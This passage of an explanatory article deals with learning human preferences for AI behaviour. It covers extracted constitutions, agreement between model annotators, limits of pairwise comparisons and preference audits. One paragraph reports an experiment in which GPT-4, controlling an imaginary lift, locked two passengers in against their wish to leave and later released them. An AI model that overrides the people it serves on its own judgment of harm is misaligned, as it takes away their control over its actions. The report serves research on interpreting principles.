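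With ICAI+, the judge model and majority vote agreed in 78.4% of comparisons, up from 73.4%, and their accuracies were within a point of each other. Most of the improvement was in majority vote. Its average gain was about six points on AlpacaEval and three each on PRISM and the Arena, while the judge gained three points on AlpacaEval and almost nothing on the other two. So developers may not have to give up much accuracy to use a combination rule that people can check.

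The exceptions also move some of the weighing into the principles. One ICAI+ principle favours "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". To apply it, the annotator has to weigh completeness against concision, the kind of decision the executor used to make. Majority vote may agree with the judge more often partly because each vote has become more like an overall judgement.

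### Different readings of the same principle

If ICAI+ had simply made principles clearer, different models should also have agreed more about what each principle implies. Clifford and colleagues took ten original principles from each of six models and had every model apply all 60, then did the same with ICAI+ principles.

| Agreement | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
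| Which response it favours, if both models think it applies | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles too, but its detailed results give 72.2%. Rewriting the principles barely changed which response the models thought a principle favoured, and the models agreed slightly less about when a principle applied.

One model that applied the original principles repeatedly disagreed with itself on 19.5% of votes about which response they favoured, even at the setting that makes its output as repeatable as possible. Two different models disagreed on about 28% of votes on average, so most of the disagreement between models looks like instability. The researchers, however, conclude that much of it reflects real differences in how models interpret a principle. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also raises the average disagreement. It agreed with the others about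 66% of the time, while the other five agreed with each other about 75% of the time.

Even a list with a fixed order of priority needs interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank avoiding harm to humans above obeying them. Two passengers wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them, then released them later because keeping them there might do more harm. The order of the laws was clear, but GPT-4 still had to decide what counted as harm.

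### Different constitutions with the same accuracy

Different models also extract different principles from the same choices. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 reconstructed 65.7% of the test choices using the constitution it had extracted, and GPT-4o-mini reconstructed 66.0% using its own. DeepSeek's principles were often about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while GPT-4o-mini's were more about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice, including on cleaning and managing cash flow.

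Such constitutions may favour the same responses for different reasons, but they can also be equally accurate while favouring different responses. If each is right on 66 of 100 comparisons, they might both be right on as few as 32, so equal accuracy alone is weak evidence that they describe the same preferences. Clifford and colleagues don't report how often these two constitutions led to the same choice.

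The judge's own preferences can also make up for a poor list. A principle about cash flow, for example, is irrelevant to most conversations, which leaves the judge to choose by its own preferences. When majority vote replaced the judge, DeepSeek's constitution reconstructed 65.2% of the choices and GPT-4o-mini's reconstructed 60.8%. With only 400 test comparisons, that difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the two lists may have looked equally good partly because of the models that applied them.

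Accuracy therefore shows at most that one combination of list, annotator and executor reproduces a certain share of the choices. To explain people's choices, a constitution should also remain accurate when a different model applies its principles, and it should predict what people choose when a property it names is changed. If GPT-4o-mini's constitution explains the choices, adding an invitation to elaborate should make people like a response more. DeepSeek's constitution gives no particular reason to expect that. An experiment could test this, but more comparisons of the same kind might never show which list is the better explanation.

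### Preferences about a whole pattern of behaviour

Pairwise comparisons can also miss preferences that people may have about how a model behaves across many requests. Flanigan and Si (2026) set out a theory of such preferences in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They define a decision rule $F$ as a specification of which output to give for every input. In their model, one person has several priorities, and each priority $j$ gives every decision rule $F$ a score $u_j(F)$.

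A pairwise comparison asks about two outputs, $y$ and $y'$, for one input $x$. Let $F_{x\to y}$ be the decision rule that gives $y$ for $x$ and otherwise behaves like $F$. The projection gap is

$$\Delta_j^F(y,y';x) = u_j(F_{x\to y}) - u_j(F_{x\to y'})$$

It measures how much better $y$ is than $y'$ according to priority $j$, if the model behaves like $F$ on everything else. For some priorities, the rest of the behaviour makes no difference. For instance, a spelling mistake in one answer is equally bad whatever the other answers contain. Flanigan and Si call such priorities perfectly separable.

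Equal treatment is different. In an invented example, one user asks for a criticism of party A's budget and another asks for a criticism of party B's. A model can answer each request bluntly or gently. Someone who wants the parties treated alike scores the pair of answers 1 if they have the same tone and 0 if they don't. Now suppose this person compares two answers about party A.

| Answer about party B | Score if A's answer is blunt | Score if A's answer is gentle | Projection gap for blunt |
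|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Gentle | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A rater who assumes the model is blunt about party B should choose the blunt answer, and one who assumes it is gentle should choose the gentle answer, even though both have the same priority. Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable when, as here, the gap is the same size for every possible decision rule but favours $y$ for half of the rules and $y'$ for the other half.

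They show that the Bradley–Terry model and other models that give each response a single score describe a special case, in which all of the person's priorities are perfectly separable and the person is never undecided. In that case, any noise in the answers depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

They also prove that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal how much a perfectly inseparable priority matters to a person. The gaps in favour of the blunt answer are +1 and −1, and so are the gaps in favour of the gentle one. If the person considers all the possible decision rules without singling any out, the priority supports both answers equally and can't affect the choice.

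Suppose a person gives 90% of their total weight to treating parties A and B equally, and 10% to a mild bias in favour of party A. Only the bias affects their choices, so they choose the gentle answer about party A and the blunt one about party B. A method that assumes separable priorities will infer a decision rule that always favours party A. By the person's own standards, that rule scores 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while being blunt about both parties scores 0.95.

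Less extreme priorities do leave a trace, but it can mislead. Imagine that someone wants an assistant to recommend newspaper A in 60% of its answers and newspaper B in 40%, and that there are only two requests. Let the score be minus the sum of the squared differences from these targets. One recommendation each scores −0.02, two for A score −0.32 and two for B score −0.72. For either request, recommending A gains 0.70 if the other answer recommends B, and loses 0.30 if it recommends A. Averaging these gives 0.20 in favour of A, so the person chooses A both times. A standard method would conclude that they always want A, although they would rather have one of each. (The numbers are invented, but Flanigan and Si use the same structure for dividing two goods between two people.)

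The results assume that people first combine the gaps within each priority across all possible decision rules, and only then weigh the priorities against each other. They also assume that people give no decision rule special status, which seems unrealistic for someone who has used a model and has expectations about it. If raters expect the model to be blunt about party B, their choices about party A do contain information about equal treatment, though a researcher would have to know that expectation to interpret them. The proofs therefore show that comparisons can miss a priority completely, but not how often this happens with language models. Most of the paper's examples concern simpler decisions, such as who should receive a donated kidney.

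This is still a good reason to also ask people for general principles. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI valued impartiality, which may be hard to judge from one answer. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weight of each. Even this wouldn't be enough for perfectly inseparable priorities. Researchers would need other kinds of questions and could, for example, ask people to compare two sets of answers, much as survey participants compared whole constitutions.

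### When one person is undecided

One person's priorities can also conflict. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of 20 interviews about allocating kidneys, each with three comparisons. They found signs of indecision in 18 participants, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort with choosing. If a comparison has no "can't decide" option, an undecided person's answer is still recorded as a firm choice.

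The researchers simulated people with five weighted priorities. When undecided, these people tossed a coin, followed their most important priority or chose the option most like themselves. A method that assumed the Bradley–Terry model estimated the weights with an error of 14% to 24% of the maximum. Decisions based on these estimates lost at most 2.6% of the available value on average, but the worst single decisions lost 17% to 39%.

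The method learned the weights much faster when simulated people could report indecision. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.16 when the simulated people had to choose, even though their answers followed the assumed model exactly, and 0.34 when the method discarded the questions on which they were undecided. Studies of Chatbot Arena often discard ties, so they may be losing useful information. But in the simulation, the method picked the most informative questions, and people reported their indecision accurately. Real raters might choose "can't decide" to save effort.

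### Vague principles in an audit

However, an audit may not need a complete decision rule. The auditor wants to know whether the data contain some broad pattern, such as a preference for long answers, and a rough principle may be enough to find it. Clifford and colleagues also suggest a use for the ambiguity. If a reconstructed choice changes with the combination rule or the annotator, people can examine that comparison or revise the principles before training a model on them.

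The reply is fairly convincing for strong patterns. If two models agree 72.2% of the time about which response a principle favours, and each makes random, independent mistakes, each is wrong about one time in six. A principle that raters follow in 80% of comparisons would then appear to have an accuracy of 70%, and one they follow in 60% would appear to have 57%. The pattern would look weaker than it is but keep the same direction. An auditor would need more data to detect it and would probably miss small effects.

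Systematic misreadings are a bigger problem, because more data won't remove them. Buyl and colleagues found that when there was a consensus among the principles, human raters chose against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. They call these choices arbitrary. The rates were 15.6% and 7.7% for DeepSeek-V3, 9.3% and 6.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and less than 1% on both datasets for GPT-4o. But the study also used GPT-4o to decide what each principle implied. Its low rate suggests that the consensus partly reflects GPT-4o's own preferences, so some of the human choices may be reasonable readings of the same principles. An auditor who used only one annotator couldn't distinguish those readings from arbitrary choices.

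An audit also needs principles that the data could contradict, which rules out "provide the better answer". A principle about numbered lists is much more useful, because two people can check whether a response contains a numbered list and whether raters tended to choose responses that do.

A preference audit can accurately describe what raters chose, but it is also only indirect evidence of what a trained model will do. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) notes that datasets contain a fixed set of responses, whereas a deployed model writes its own. If neither recorded response contains a clarifying question, the data can't show how often the model will ask one instead of guessing or refusing. Razeghi proves a limit on how far an audit's failure rate can differ from the rate in use, and the limit grows with the difference between the recorded responses and the model's own.

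Developers can make principles less ambiguous without making all of them narrow. He and colleagues note that broad laws attract wider agreement and adapt to unforeseen cases, but that legal systems also have courts and agencies to keep interpretation consistent. They tested two substitutes for these institutions on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots: revising rules that models interpreted differently, and giving models instructions on how to interpret a rule. Both made judgements significantly more consistent across a panel of models. Consistent judgements can still be inaccurate, since every model could settle on a reading that the people who voted for the principle would reject.

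Caputo proposes supplementing a constitution with human decisions on example cases from different contexts and cultures. This would address that problem more directly, because the examples would come from people. They could also provide part of the missing combination rule. People's decision in a case where honesty conflicts with kindness shows which one they put first in that case. A judge model could use that decision as a precedent for similar cases.
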